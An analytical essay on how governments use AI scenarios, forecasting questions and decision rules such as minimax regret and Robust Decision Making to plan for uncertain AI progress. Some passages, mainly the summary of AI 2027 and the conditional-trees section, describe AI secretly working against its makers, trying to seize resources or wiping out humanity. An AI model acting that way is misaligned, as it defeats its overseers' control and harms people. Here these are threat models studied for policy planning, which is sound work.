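The capability scale shifted between the 2023 and 2026 editions, so a score from one means little in the other. When Open Frontier replaced AI Wild West, the score fell from 3 to 1, even though the AI in Open Frontier is far more capable. AI Wild West had voice cloning and long, convincing videos, whereas Open Frontier has AI that can run cyberattacks lasting weeks.

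The expected route to job losses changed as well. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, the breakthrough is AI that can act in the physical world through robots and driverless vehicles. In Transformation Economy, AI first replaces people whose work can be done remotely, and robots are still uncommon outside industry.

Choosing which scenarios go into a set involves judging how likely they are, even when the writers decline to state probabilities. In 2023 the Office listed superintelligence that improves itself as a "wildcard", which it defined as possible but unlikely by 2030. Three years later, one of its five main scenarios, Take-Off, included AI research that automates itself and sets off rapid improvement. Take-Off is less extreme than the wildcard, in which AI surpasses every human at every task, but its place among the main scenarios is hard to explain unless the officials had come to think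 such an event more likely.

The new set is also becoming outdated. On the slow trajectory, AI in 2030 can do software tasks that would take an experienced person days, but is poor at producing novel insights. Within six months of the report, GPT-6 Astra could reportedly do tasks that take a person a working week, and AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Other parts of the description still fit, including AI's trouble with open-ended work. On the middle trajectory, AI can do tasks that take a person a month or longer by 2030. Even METR's older, slower trend would reach that length by mid-2028. The Office says its trajectories are not a simple extrapolation from any one benchmark, and METR's tasks are easier for AI than most work. Still, if a department treats the middle trajectory as the cautious choice, software capabilities may arrive years earlier than it has planned for.

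### Futures missing from the set

After the Office merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off, none of its scenarios combined high capability with open access. In the 2026 set, access scores above 3 only where capability is at its lowest. A department could therefore test its plans against all five scenarios without considering AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything and that anyone can download. Experts in 2023 had found that combination awkward but not impossible.

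No scenario combines high capability with low adoption either. Wherever capability scores 3 or more, adoption scores 4 or 5. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it generally assumes more capable AI will be more widely used, and that laws, culture or limited access could prevent this. Earlier forecasters made the same assumption about radiology and driverless cars and were wrong. A sixth scenario, in which AI is highly capable but most organisations barely use it, would test a retraining programme or a tax forecast against conditions missing from the other five.

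Five scenarios also can't show every combination of their parts, so a planner who waits for a whole scenario to come true can miss a part that happens on its own. In Take-Off, the American government controls access to the best AI, and its closest allies wait several months for limited access. In June 2026, the month the report came out, something similar happened without the rest of the scenario when the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models.

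### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used a similar method on different questions. It listed 25 factors that could change big decisions about AI, kept nine that were reasonably independent of one another, and turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question. Two examples are whether AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster, and whether any developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors.

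Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The Centre's researchers discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. After advice from 20 experts, none directly affiliated with industry, they ended up with five scenarios, several of which have alternative endings. They considered giving the scenarios likelihoods but decided against it.

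One of their rules was that America and China would not start an AI arms race unless AI could already automate AI research. This removed 128 of the 512 combinations. They reasoned that AI would probably not become an urgent matter of national security without the rapid gains from automated research. But governments act on what they expect, as America did when it began building an atomic bomb before anyone knew that one would work. In Open Frontier, the British scenario, AI speeds up research without fully automating it, and the world still splits into American and Chinese blocs with frequent cyberattacks between them. Two careful teams can disagree about which combinations are consistent, and a reader who sees only the finished scenarios won't know which disagreements shaped them.

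The Centre also left out futures in which powerful open models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did this to keep the number of scenarios manageable and because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because it thought such futures unlikely. The set is therefore good for finding dangers but bad for weighing them against the benefits of open models. The Centre left job losses out of its nine questions too, because it saw them as largely a result of how autonomous AI becomes. The British included them, so an employment ministry would get more from their set.

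The precise definitions are useful because people can check whether they have been met. Lifland and colleagues' estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic implies that the answer to the question about AI research was still no in autumn 2026. Nobody can say with similar confidence whether the world has reached a 3 on the British scale for adoption.

The finished scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) also differ from the British ones in form, because each is told as a chronological story. In The Plateau, developers run short of high-quality data and investors lose patience. At the start of 2027 an invented company, FrontierAI, gambles on a training run with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. In one ending the result is only slightly better, AI shares crash, and AI becomes a cheap and useful tool. In the other the gamble works, and four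 months later a rival releases an open model that is nearly as good and has built-in safeguards. By December researchers have broken the safeguards, and criminals use altered copies of the model to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments.

In the second ending, governments ban the publication of such models in 2028, when copies are already everywhere. Readers can see from the order of events that a ban works only if it comes before the release, a lesson that a description of the world in 2030 would leave out. The British scenarios mostly describe where the world ends up, so they are less useful for working out when to act.

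A scenario that ties events to dates quickly becomes outdated. In Özcan and colleagues' scenario, AI progress levels off by late 2026, but METR's measurements were rising faster than before at that point. A plateau could still come later, but a planner who wants to use this scenario now would have to rewrite its first two years.

### One story with two endings

*AI 2027* goes further in the same direction, following a single invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over more and more of its research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. In autumn 2027, researchers find signs that the newest AI is working against its makers. In one ending, the company continues anyway, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company goes back to an older system that people can control better, and a small group ends up in charge of a superintelligence.

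The British scenarios leave out new British policy and vary other conditions. *AI 2027* follows a single world up to a decision, then branches according to what is decided. Readers can see who would have to decide, what those people would know and how little time they would have. Readers can also find the step they disagree with more easily than they could in a table of scores.

But a policy that does well in both endings has been tested against only one timeline, because both depend on the same very fast progress. The story contains no data shortage, no market crash and no strong open model that changes the course of events. The date in the title may also lead people to read it as a forecast, although Lifland, one of the authors, expected a superhuman coder about three years later than in the story. The story is still useful for testing plans, provided readers know that its own authors think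 the future it describes will probably take longer to arrive.

The rapid takeoff in *AI 2027* resembles those in the other sets, with automated research, a race between America and China, and neglected safety. The teams had not worked separately, so the resemblance does not show that they reached the same conclusion independently. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, were among the experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations, and the Centre used the project's figures to help set upper limits on computing power in its own scenarios. Two other people advised both the Centre and the British officials who wrote the 2026 set. Sarma and colleagues also thank Kokotajlo for his comments. Consulting the people who know a small field best is reasonable, but it means that a blind spot in one set is likely to appear in the others.

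### Playing through a crisis

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, officials take part in a simulated crisis and must decide how to respond with only incomplete information, instead of working from a finished story. The format goes back to exercises RAND ran in the 1990s on nuclear weapons and attacks on computer networks. Players in those exercises dealt with a future crisis and its aftermath, then returned to the present and asked what the government should have done beforehand.

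An exercise of this kind can reveal practical failures that a written scenario tends to skip. Someone playing a minister who wants to shut down an AI system has to find out who has the legal power to give that order, whether the company will obey it, and which hospitals depend on the system, while someone writing a story can simply say that the government shuts it down. This may be the most useful design for the British emergency team, since the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has already concluded that the government lacks some of the powers it would need.

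The crisis has to fit into a few hours, so slow changes such as the loss of entry-level jobs hardly feature. The results also depend on who is playing and what the organisers tell them, as they did in RAND's 2024 wargames. If one group of officials decides to shut a system down, that may reflect the script or the loudest player. Running the same crisis with several groups would help to separate the two, but it takes many more hours of senior officials' time. And since the exercise begins when the crisis does, the players can't learn from it how likely such a crisis is, or whether they should have spent the time on a different one.

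## Whether scenario exercises improve judgement

A well-told story can make a crisis seem more likely than it is. Suppose a scenario has five steps: an AI company automates its research, a rival steals the result, the company cuts its safety tests to stay ahead, the AI starts working against its makers, and nobody notices for months. If each step has an 80% chance and the steps are independent, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Adding a sixth independent step with an 80% chance lowers the chance of the whole scenario to 26%.

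Steps in a story are seldom independent. If five steps each have an 80% chance, and one hidden cause makes them all happen together or not at all, the whole story also has an 80% chance. If the steps tend to prevent one another, the story's chance can fall to zero. Adding a step can never make the story more likely, however the steps are related.

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader one that includes it, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though every future that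 fits the second description also fits the first. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) warn in *A Better Crystal Ball* that people might make the same mistake about China by rating a war that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait as more likely than a war that starts for any reason.

### Tetlock's experiments

Consultants sell scenario exercises as a remedy for overconfidence, on the theory that people who have imagined several futures will be less sure of any one of them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this on political experts. He asked for their probabilities before and after they worked through many scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. According to a summary on Econlib (2006), the probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should when only one of the outcomes can happen. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for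 Canada added up to 158%.

Each story had made its own outcome seem more likely, and the experts had not lowered their probabilities for the other outcomes to compensate. Rescaling the numbers to add up to 100% doesn't correct the distortion. Suppose an expert starts with a 75% chance that Canada holds together and 25% that it breaks up (invented figures). After the exercise, she gives 70% to holding together and a total of 88% to the various ways of breaking up. Dividing everything by 1.58 brings the sum back to 100%, but the chance of a break-up is now 56%, more than double her original estimate, even though she has learned nothing new about Canada.

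According to LeCompte's review of Tetlock's book, *Expert Political Judgment*, the effect was larger for experts than for well-informed non-specialists, and larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same. Adding detail increased it. It was also larger among "foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas and question their own views, than among "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory. Foxes usually forecast better, but when Tetlock's experts had to face their faulty sums, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had reached during the exercise, as the expert in the example did.

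The exercises also made forecasts less accurate, though the evidence for this is limited. Probabilities that total 158% are wrong whatever happens, but the accuracy scores depended on the outcome. Canada stayed together, so anything that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to lower the experts' scores. If Quebec had left, the same exercise might have raised them. Similarly, forecasters of AI benchmarks have mostly expected too little change since 2021, so an exercise that made them expect more might have improved their forecasts by luck.

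Tetlock did find one benefit. Exercises about the past partly corrected people's tendency to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were.

Scenario work may have done better in a later forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Forecasters received less than an hour of training a year, either in probability or in developing scenarios. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes this as a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases improved their judgement. Those who trained in scenarios learned to look for driving forces and consider best and worst cases, but they also learned to make their probabilities add up to 100%. Any gain may have come from that check, which probably makes it safer to imagine many futures.

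### Effects on decisions

Many scenario planners want better plans and never ask for probabilities, so they can fairly object that Tetlock tested something else. By 1981, 38% of America's thousand largest companies said they used scenarios, yet researchers have rarely tested whether the method improves decisions. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) reviewed the evidence in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* and found only three experiments on managerial judgement, all with students. In one, business students became less sure of their forecasts, but in another, psychology students became more sure. In the third, scenarios made people less sensitive to how a choice was worded, and the participants rated their own decisions as better.

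A separate study found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and made higher profits, but this may be because successful firms have more time and money for such exercises. Success stories also leave the effect of scenario planning uncertain. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* reports that a scenario called "Brave New World" convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail shops, but nobody can know whether they would have done so without it.

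Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops in which experts advised American transport agencies on real investments for the next 30 years. Each expert spent the morning on one scenario and the afternoon comparing it with the others. At a seaport, average confidence was 81% before and after, even though almost 70% of the individual judgements changed. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways of investing. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%.

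This result is the most encouraging one for AI planners, because they will probably have to change their plans. But the workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone. A day of talking to colleagues without scenarios might have had the same effect. Participants could also read in the questionnaire itself which options were more flexible.

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students 20 weeks of sales figures for phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the next week's sales. The figures varied at random around 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast. The control group, which saw only the figures, missed that forecast by 17 units on average. Students who also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario missed it by 23 or 24. They seem to have believed whichever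 scenario matched the latest week's sales and discounted the other.

The scenarios contained no real information about sales, so they could not have improved these forecasts. They could have made the students less overconfident, as scenarios are supposed to do, but they did not. However, forecasting next week's sales is very different from making a national plan for AI.

The best evidence in favour comes from an experiment on managing a fishery. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) gave some participants scenarios and others forecasts. Those with scenarios more often chose strategies that performed well across the full range of conditions, largely because they focused more on the worst cases. Whether that leads to better decisions depends on how likely the worst cases are, because people who give them too much weight will give up other benefits for protection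 they rarely need.

The evidence that scenario exercises improve judgement is thin, even though the method is more than half a century old. Frith and Tapinos (2020) complain that most of the literature asserts that scenario planning works but rarely shows how any part of the process produces a result. Good scenarios can also have no effect. *Looking back on looking forward*, a review for the European Environment Agency, attributes this to irrelevant content, lack of support from key people, and scenarios poorly embedded in the organisations meant to use them.

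### Objections to the set itself

A handful of scenarios will almost certainly leave out what actually happens. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI governance, describes a project in which researchers derived four scenarios from 15,116,544 possible combinations of 14 uncertainties. Defenders reply that scenarios are for practice. Kahn wanted them to supply "ersatz experience" of situations nobody had lived through. Similarly, a fire drill that assumes a fire in the kitchen still teaches people the way out if one starts in the attic.

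The case for scenario exercises depends on whether the practice carries over to situations the scenarios did not cover. Organisers could test this by training one group of officials on a set of AI scenarios, leaving another untrained, and putting both through a simulated crisis that resembles none of the scenarios. Widening the set of scenarios is a weak alternative. RAND once described four futures for China, in which the country dominates the world, becomes a leading power, stagnates or collapses. Scoblic and Tetlock point out that a set covering rise, fall and everything in between gives a policymaker little idea what to do.

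The organiser's choice of uncertainties also shapes the conclusions. If one organiser varies the speed of AI progress and the level of international cooperation, and another varies the speed of progress and the scale of job losses, the first will probably recommend treaties and the second will probably recommend retraining. Convergence Analysis accepts that no single set of uncertainties is correct.

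The seaport workshop shows that a scenario can strongly influence experts' judgement. Phadnis and colleagues assigned experts to scenarios at random. When experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in the investment's favour, compared with 31% for investments the group had found wasteful. This result is partly circular, because the same people judged the investment both times. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% overall.

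One way to limit the organiser's influence is "scenario discovery", which Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) test in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*. A computer searches many simulated futures for the conditions in which a proposed policy misses its goals, and those conditions become the scenarios. This ties the scenarios to an actual decision, but somebody still has to build the simulation and choose what goes into it.

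A third objection is that people treat the middle scenario as the forecast. Planners commonly present a best, a middle and a worst case, as OTexts' *Scenario forecasting* notes, and the middle one looks like the sensible bet. Goodwin and colleagues left it out of their experiment to draw attention to the extremes, but their students favoured whichever extreme fitted the latest number. Using an even number of scenarios removes the middle one but doesn't stop people looking for a favourite. Officials might do the same with the British scenarios, favouring Take-Off after a record test score and Slow Burn after a fall in AI shares.

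### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Scenario planners have good reasons to leave probabilities out. Unprecedented situations offer no past cases to calculate from, and a department that sees 40% beside one scenario may stop reading the others. It is also unclear what the number would describe, because the exact story has almost no chance of coming true in every detail and "something like Take-Off" has no clear boundary. Planners would also have to wait a long time to learn whether the numbers were accurate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

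Marginal Revolution's *Allegedly Unique Events* (2019) challenges people who refuse to put probabilities on unique events. It asks whether they really believe that nuclear war was no more likely during the Cuban missile crisis than just afterwards, when Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and signed a partial test ban. Anyone who thinks it was more likely during the crisis has compared two probabilities for an event with no precedent. Tetlock adds that researchers can test the objection by collecting events that critics call unique and checking whether forecasters do better than chance on them.

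Good forecasters do better than random guessing on short-range political questions. But Scoblic and Tetlock concede that even the best become increasingly hard to distinguish from random guessers three to five years ahead, so their short-range success is little help with a scenario for 2040.

The practical case for assigning probabilities to scenarios is stronger. Convergence Analysis, which promotes scenario planning, accepts that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others. A planner therefore has to judge which scenarios are more likely, even if they don't state that judgement openly. The Department of Health and Social Care made such a judgement implicitly when it dropped the two slow scenarios.

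A reasonable compromise is to give probabilities to clearly defined events within a scenario, such as AI outperforming experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2030, but not to the story around them. If planners want a probability for each scenario, they should define the scenarios so that they don't overlap, add a "none of these" option, and make the probabilities total 100%.

### Question clusters

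Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenario planning with forecasting. Planners would write scenarios for the distant future, and forecasters would then answer a cluster of short-range questions to indicate which scenario is approaching. For example, Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) contrasts a scenario in which COVID-19 soon fades with one in which it lasts for years and undoes globalisation. No president could prepare fully for both, but forecasts of near-term events could show which one to take more seriously.

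Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will China threaten American interests?" fails this test. For the scenario in which China dominates the world by 2050, Scoblic and Tetlock suggested asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023.

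Neither event happened, but this is weak evidence against Chinese dominance in 2050, because both were unlikely even in a world heading towards it. A sign is useful only if it is much more likely under one scenario than under the others.

Planners can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a sign should change the probability they give a scenario. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials give a 20% chance to a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself. They choose as their sign an independent finding, by the end of 2027, that AI has made some company's research at least three times faster. They think the sign has a 60% chance of appearing if the scenario is coming and a 15% chance if it isn't. The chance of both the scenario and the sign is 0.20 × 0.60, or 12%. The chance of the sign without the scenario is 0.80 × 0.15, also 12%. If the sign appears, the two possibilities are equally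 likely, so the scenario's probability rises from 20% to 50%. If 2027 ends without the sign, the probability falls to 10.5%.

The table compares this sign with two others. The last column gives the average change in the scenario's probability, in either direction, once the officials know whether the sign has appeared.

| Sign | Chance if the scenario is coming | Chance otherwise | Scenario's probability if seen | Scenario's probability if not seen | Average change |
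|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sign | 60% | 15% | 50% | 10.5% | 14 points |
| Common sign | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% | 6 points |
| Rare, dramatic sign | 6% | 0.1% | 94% | 19% | 2 points |

The dramatic sign would nearly settle the question, but it will probably never appear, so officials who watched only for it would usually learn almost nothing.

They can also learn something before a sign appears. The sign initially has a 24% chance of appearing (12% plus 12%). If forecasters later raise that to 50%, the scenario's probability should rise to about 30%, halfway between its probability without the sign (10.5%) and with it (50%). This assumes that the news behind the new forecast affects the scenario's probability only by changing the chance of the sign. Scoblic and Tetlock consider this early warning the main advantage over older intelligence checklists, which could give a warning only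 after something had happened.

A second sign with the same percentages would raise the scenario's probability from 50% to 80%, but only if it is independent of the first. A rise in the same company's test scores may add almost nothing. Clusters should therefore mix different kinds of sign, such as research speed, chip sales and new laws. Tetlock said in a class published by Edge (2015) that early-warning indicators also have to be updated from year to year, because forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look.

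### Conditional trees

Choosing good signs is a separate skill, and the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to make it systematic. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and then which earlier events would change that estimate. The result is a tree of conditional forecasts, in which each branch gives the probability of extinction if an event happens or if it doesn't.

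The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight forecasters with outstanding records then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view of extinction. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information. Like the last column of the table above, this is high when an event is both reasonably likely and important. They compared some of the questions with the ten most popular suitable AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average.

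Forecasters would learn little about extinction even from the best question, which asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. It scored 6.3% on a scale where 100% would remove all uncertainty about extinction. The best question from the forecasting sites scored 0.28%, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to those sites because their users pick questions that interest them and are not trying to predict extinction.

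The numbers are also fragile because they come from only eight people, who often spent less than a minute per question on events most of them considered very unlikely. The experts who suggested the questions were mostly worried about AI, and 13 of the 21 put the chance of extinction above 10%. They tended to value signs about advanced capabilities and about whether AI shares human aims, while the more sceptical superforecasters wanted to see actual harm. A government that used only one group's signs could therefore miss the evidence most likely to persuade the other.

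A tree does make inconsistent probabilities easy to spot. The overall probability must equal the average of the two branches, weighted by the chance of each. In the Bayes example, 0.24 × 50% plus 0.76 × 10.5% gives 20%. If someone estimates 20% overall, 50% with the sign and 25% without it, both branches are above the overall figure, which is the kind of mistake Tetlock's experts made.

McCaslin and colleagues did not require conditional forecasts to be claims about cause and effect, but they are easy to misread that way. A forecaster may think extinction more likely if a company reports that its AI has tried to seize resources, but banning such reports would not make anyone safer. Similarly, governments are more likely to impose emergency rules when the danger is already high, so the forecast risk may be higher with the rules than without them, even if the rules help. To judge a policy,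 a minister should ask what would happen if the government adopted it for reasons unrelated to the danger.

It is also uncertain whether people will change their minds in the way they predict. Someone who says a disaster would triple her estimate may decide, when one happens, that it doesn't count. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as the first questions resolve in 2030.

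## Choosing actions when probabilities are disputed

A government with several scenarios and no agreed probabilities still has to set a budget, and a plan that suits one scenario may do badly in another. Decision theorists have several rules for choosing in this position, some of which need no probabilities. People who accept the same facts can reach different answers by using different rules.

### One table, four rules

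Suppose a government preparing for AI emergencies can wait, build capacity steadily over several years, or start a crash programme now. Suppose also that AI progress can be slow, continue at its present pace, or turn into a take-off. The losses below are invented, and each combines the cost of the plan with the damage it fails to prevent.

| Plan | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
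| Wait | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Build steadily | 10 | 15 | 60 |
| Crash programme | 35 | 30 | 30 |

The usual rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of its losses in each scenario multiplied by that scenario's probability. If the three scenarios are equally likely, the expected loss is 46.7 for waiting, 28.3 for steady building and 31.7 for the crash programme, so steady building is best.

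A planner who refuses to give probabilities could choose the plan with the smallest worst-case loss. The worst-case loss is 100 for waiting, 60 for steady building and 35 for the crash programme, so this rule selects the crash programme. Because the rule uses only each plan's worst case, it would select the crash programme even if steady building had no losses under slow and continued progress. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a 2025 review of models that link climate and the economy, finds that decisions made this way are often too conservative.

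Minimax regret is a milder rule. A plan's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best plan for that scenario, and the rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Plan | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 25 | 70 | 70 |
| Build steadily | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Crash programme | 35 | 15 | 0 | 35 |

Steady building now ranks first. It loses 60 under take-off, but even the best plan would lose 30, so only the other 30 counts as regret.

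The result is fragile. If steady building lost 66 under take-off instead of 60, its largest regret would be 36 and the crash programme would win. Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the result. An adviser who wanted the crash programme could get it chosen by proposing to close every data centre in the country, with losses of 90, 80 and 20. Closure would not be chosen, because its largest regret is 90, but it would lower the best available loss under take-off from 30 to 20. Steady building's largest regret would then rise to 40, while the crash programme's would stay at 35.

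Satisficing means setting a limit and accepting any plan that stays within it, so the result depends on the limit chosen. With a limit of 35 on losses, only the crash programme passes in every scenario. With a limit of 60, steady building passes too, and the planner needs another reason to choose between them. With a limit of 30 on regret, only steady building passes.

### The 40% threshold

Planners who disagree about probabilities may still agree on what to do. Let *p* be the probability of take-off, and split the remaining probability equally between slow and continued progress. The expected losses are then:

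- Wait: 20 + 80*p*
- Build steadily: 12.5 + 47.5*p*
- Crash programme: 32.5 − 2.5*p*

Steady building is always better than waiting here, and it is better than the crash programme until *p* reaches 40%. An official who puts take-off at 5% and another who puts it at 30% can therefore sign the same budget, because they need to know only whether the probability is above or below 40%. A small error near the threshold also does little harm, since at 45% steady building is only 2.5 worse than the crash programme.

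Some forecasters' estimates fall on different sides of the threshold, though. If AI better than any human expert counts as take-off, Erdil's 20% estimate is below the threshold and supports steady building, while most of the 35% to 65% range from Lifland and colleagues is above it.

The threshold depends somewhat on the equal split. It rises to 45% if all the remaining probability goes to slow progress and falls to 33% if it all goes to continued progress. Waiting is best only if slow progress is at least 71% likely, and it can't be best once the chance of take-off reaches 20%.

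The losses matter much more. If steady building loses *L* under take-off and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold is 20/(*L* − 10). A catastrophic loss of 1,000 gives a threshold of about 2%, assuming the crash programme would still hold the loss to 30. If the programme could only reduce a loss of 60 to 55, the threshold would be 80%. Officials might therefore make more progress by debating whether a crash programme would work than by debating when AGI will arrive.

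A planner can also trust forecasters partly. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) derives the best policy when forecasts are known to be calibrated only in some respects. Under this policy, the planner finds the least favourable probabilities consistent with what is known and acts as if they were correct. If the forecasts are calibrated in the ways that matter for the decision, the planner can act on them directly, even if they are not fully calibrated.

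A rough way to apply this to the table is to accept a range of probabilities and choose the plan whose worst expected loss within that range is smallest. If take-off is between 10% and 40% likely, the worst expected loss is 31.5 for steady building and 32.3 for the crash programme, so steady building is the better choice under this rule. If the range extends to 50%, the figure for steady building rises to 36.3, and the crash programme becomes the better choice. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) object that rules like this give the most extreme probabilities too much influence.

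### Whether under-preparing costs more

People often argue that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. This is true of the invented losses in the table, where waiting has a regret of 70 under take-off, twice the crash programme's regret of 35 under slow progress.

Sarma and colleagues describe both the benefits and the risks of preparing early. Even if transformative AI arrives only in 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s can use its technical staff, tests of AI systems and ways to monitor progress in the meantime. But badly designed rules could shut out open-source developers, leave a few companies in control of powerful AI, and stop defenders from using the AI tools that already exist.

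The two sides are partly arguing about different actions. The case for preparing early is strongest for spending on staff and tests, while the case against it is strongest for restrictions on companies and researchers. A government could accept both arguments by hiring early and restricting late, but this fails if the danger comes from a system it should have restricted earlier.

The asymmetry also supports some preparation more strongly than it supports the maximum. If the table included only waiting and a crash programme, the crash programme would be better once take-off was more than about 15% likely. With steady building also available, the crash programme is the best choice only above 40%. Considering only "prepare" or "don't prepare" therefore makes the most drastic plan look better than it is.

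Sarma and colleagues recommend looking first for actions that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as building government expertise, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only on some timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AGI is close, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if it isn't. For security, they advise planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines.

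That advice is sensible for deciding what to buy, but it doesn't help much with deciding how much to spend. A budget can be ten times too large even if every item in it would be useful in every scenario.

### Robust Decision Making

A planner can fill in the table by hand for three plans and three scenarios. A real plan has many more parts and can fail for reasons nobody thought to list. Around 2000, Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM), which uses computers to look for those failures. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts RDM with analysis that starts from a best estimate of the future.

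Planners simulate a proposed plan across many futures, often hundreds or thousands. They then use scenario discovery to find what the futures where it fails have in common, change the plan, and run it again. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes this as stress-testing strategies.

As a simple example, suppose a government starts building an emergency team when AI's time horizon is 40 hours, and the team takes two years to build. Nobody knows how fast the horizon will double or how long it must get before AI is dangerous enough to need the team. The table uses two possible values for each and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

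| Doubling time | AI becomes dangerous at | Time until then | Is the team ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Month-long tasks | 7 months | No |
| 7 months | Month-long tasks | 14 months | No |
| 3.6 months | Year-long tasks | 20 months | No |
| 7 months | Year-long tasks | 40 months | Yes |

The plan works only if progress is slow and the danger comes late. The planners might therefore add an interim team, borrowed from other departments within four months, which would be in place in all four futures. They would vary the size of the emergency on the next run, and might find that the interim team is too small for a big one.

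A full analysis has many more uncertain quantities. Mogensen and Thorstad describe one, published by Robalino and Lempert in 2000, on whether governments should subsidise energy-efficient technology as well as tax carbon. Robalino and Lempert simulated energy users whose choices affected the economy and, through it, each other's later choices. They compared a tax, a subsidy, and both together.

Some inputs were well known, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialization, but others had only a plausible range. There were far too many combinations to test them all, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 to represent the rest. The researchers then found the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, varied those, and calculated each policy's regret in every resulting scenario.

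They found that the combined policy could beat a tax alone if energy users had different preferences and either the new technology got cheaper as production grew or people learned about it by adopting it. The combined policy was preferable when serious climate damage and these departures from simple economic theory were both at least moderately likely. The last step of an RDM analysis is to search the full range of inputs for futures that contradict the recommendation.

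This answer identifies the facts that the choice depends on, which makes it more useful than "subsidise" or "don't subsidise". People who disagree about climate damage can see whether their disagreement affects the policy.

The developers of robust decision making (RDM) call a strategy robust if its regret is small over a wide range of plausible futures, but Mogensen and Thorstad found no rule for how small the regret must be, so the planner decides. Minimax regret, unlike RDM, can rule out a plan because it does badly in a single future, even if it does well in a thousand others.

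The two approaches can be combined. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) takes 100 versions of a climate-economy model and finds the best policy for each, averaging over the uncertain inputs within that version. It then chooses the policy whose largest regret across all the versions is smallest, which leads to faster emissions cuts. AI planners could likewise minimize expected losses where they have decent probabilities and the largest regret where they don't.

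Whether RDM leads to better decisions is still mostly unknown. Mogensen and Thorstad wrote in 2020 that it was too young to have a suitable track record, since its users make policies whose effects take decades to appear. RDM also needs a simulation, and nobody has a trusted one of how AI, companies and governments affect each other. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a forum post, suggests starting with software for the parts of that system that interest many research groups. Until somebody builds and tests such a model, even a large set of simulated AI futures may mostly repeat the same few guesses.

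### Probabilities by the back door

Bayesians, who think a rational planner should put probabilities on whatever is uncertain, object that robustness implicitly relies on probabilities. For example, planners might count the scenarios in which each plan loses 30 or less. In the table, steady building and the crash programme both pass this test in two out of three scenarios. If planners split take-off into two scenarios with the same losses, one where a company loses control of its AI and one where criminals steal it, the crash programme passes in three out of four and steady building in two. If they split slow progress instead, steady building wins by the same margin. Either split breaks the tie, even though the planners have learned nothing new about AI.

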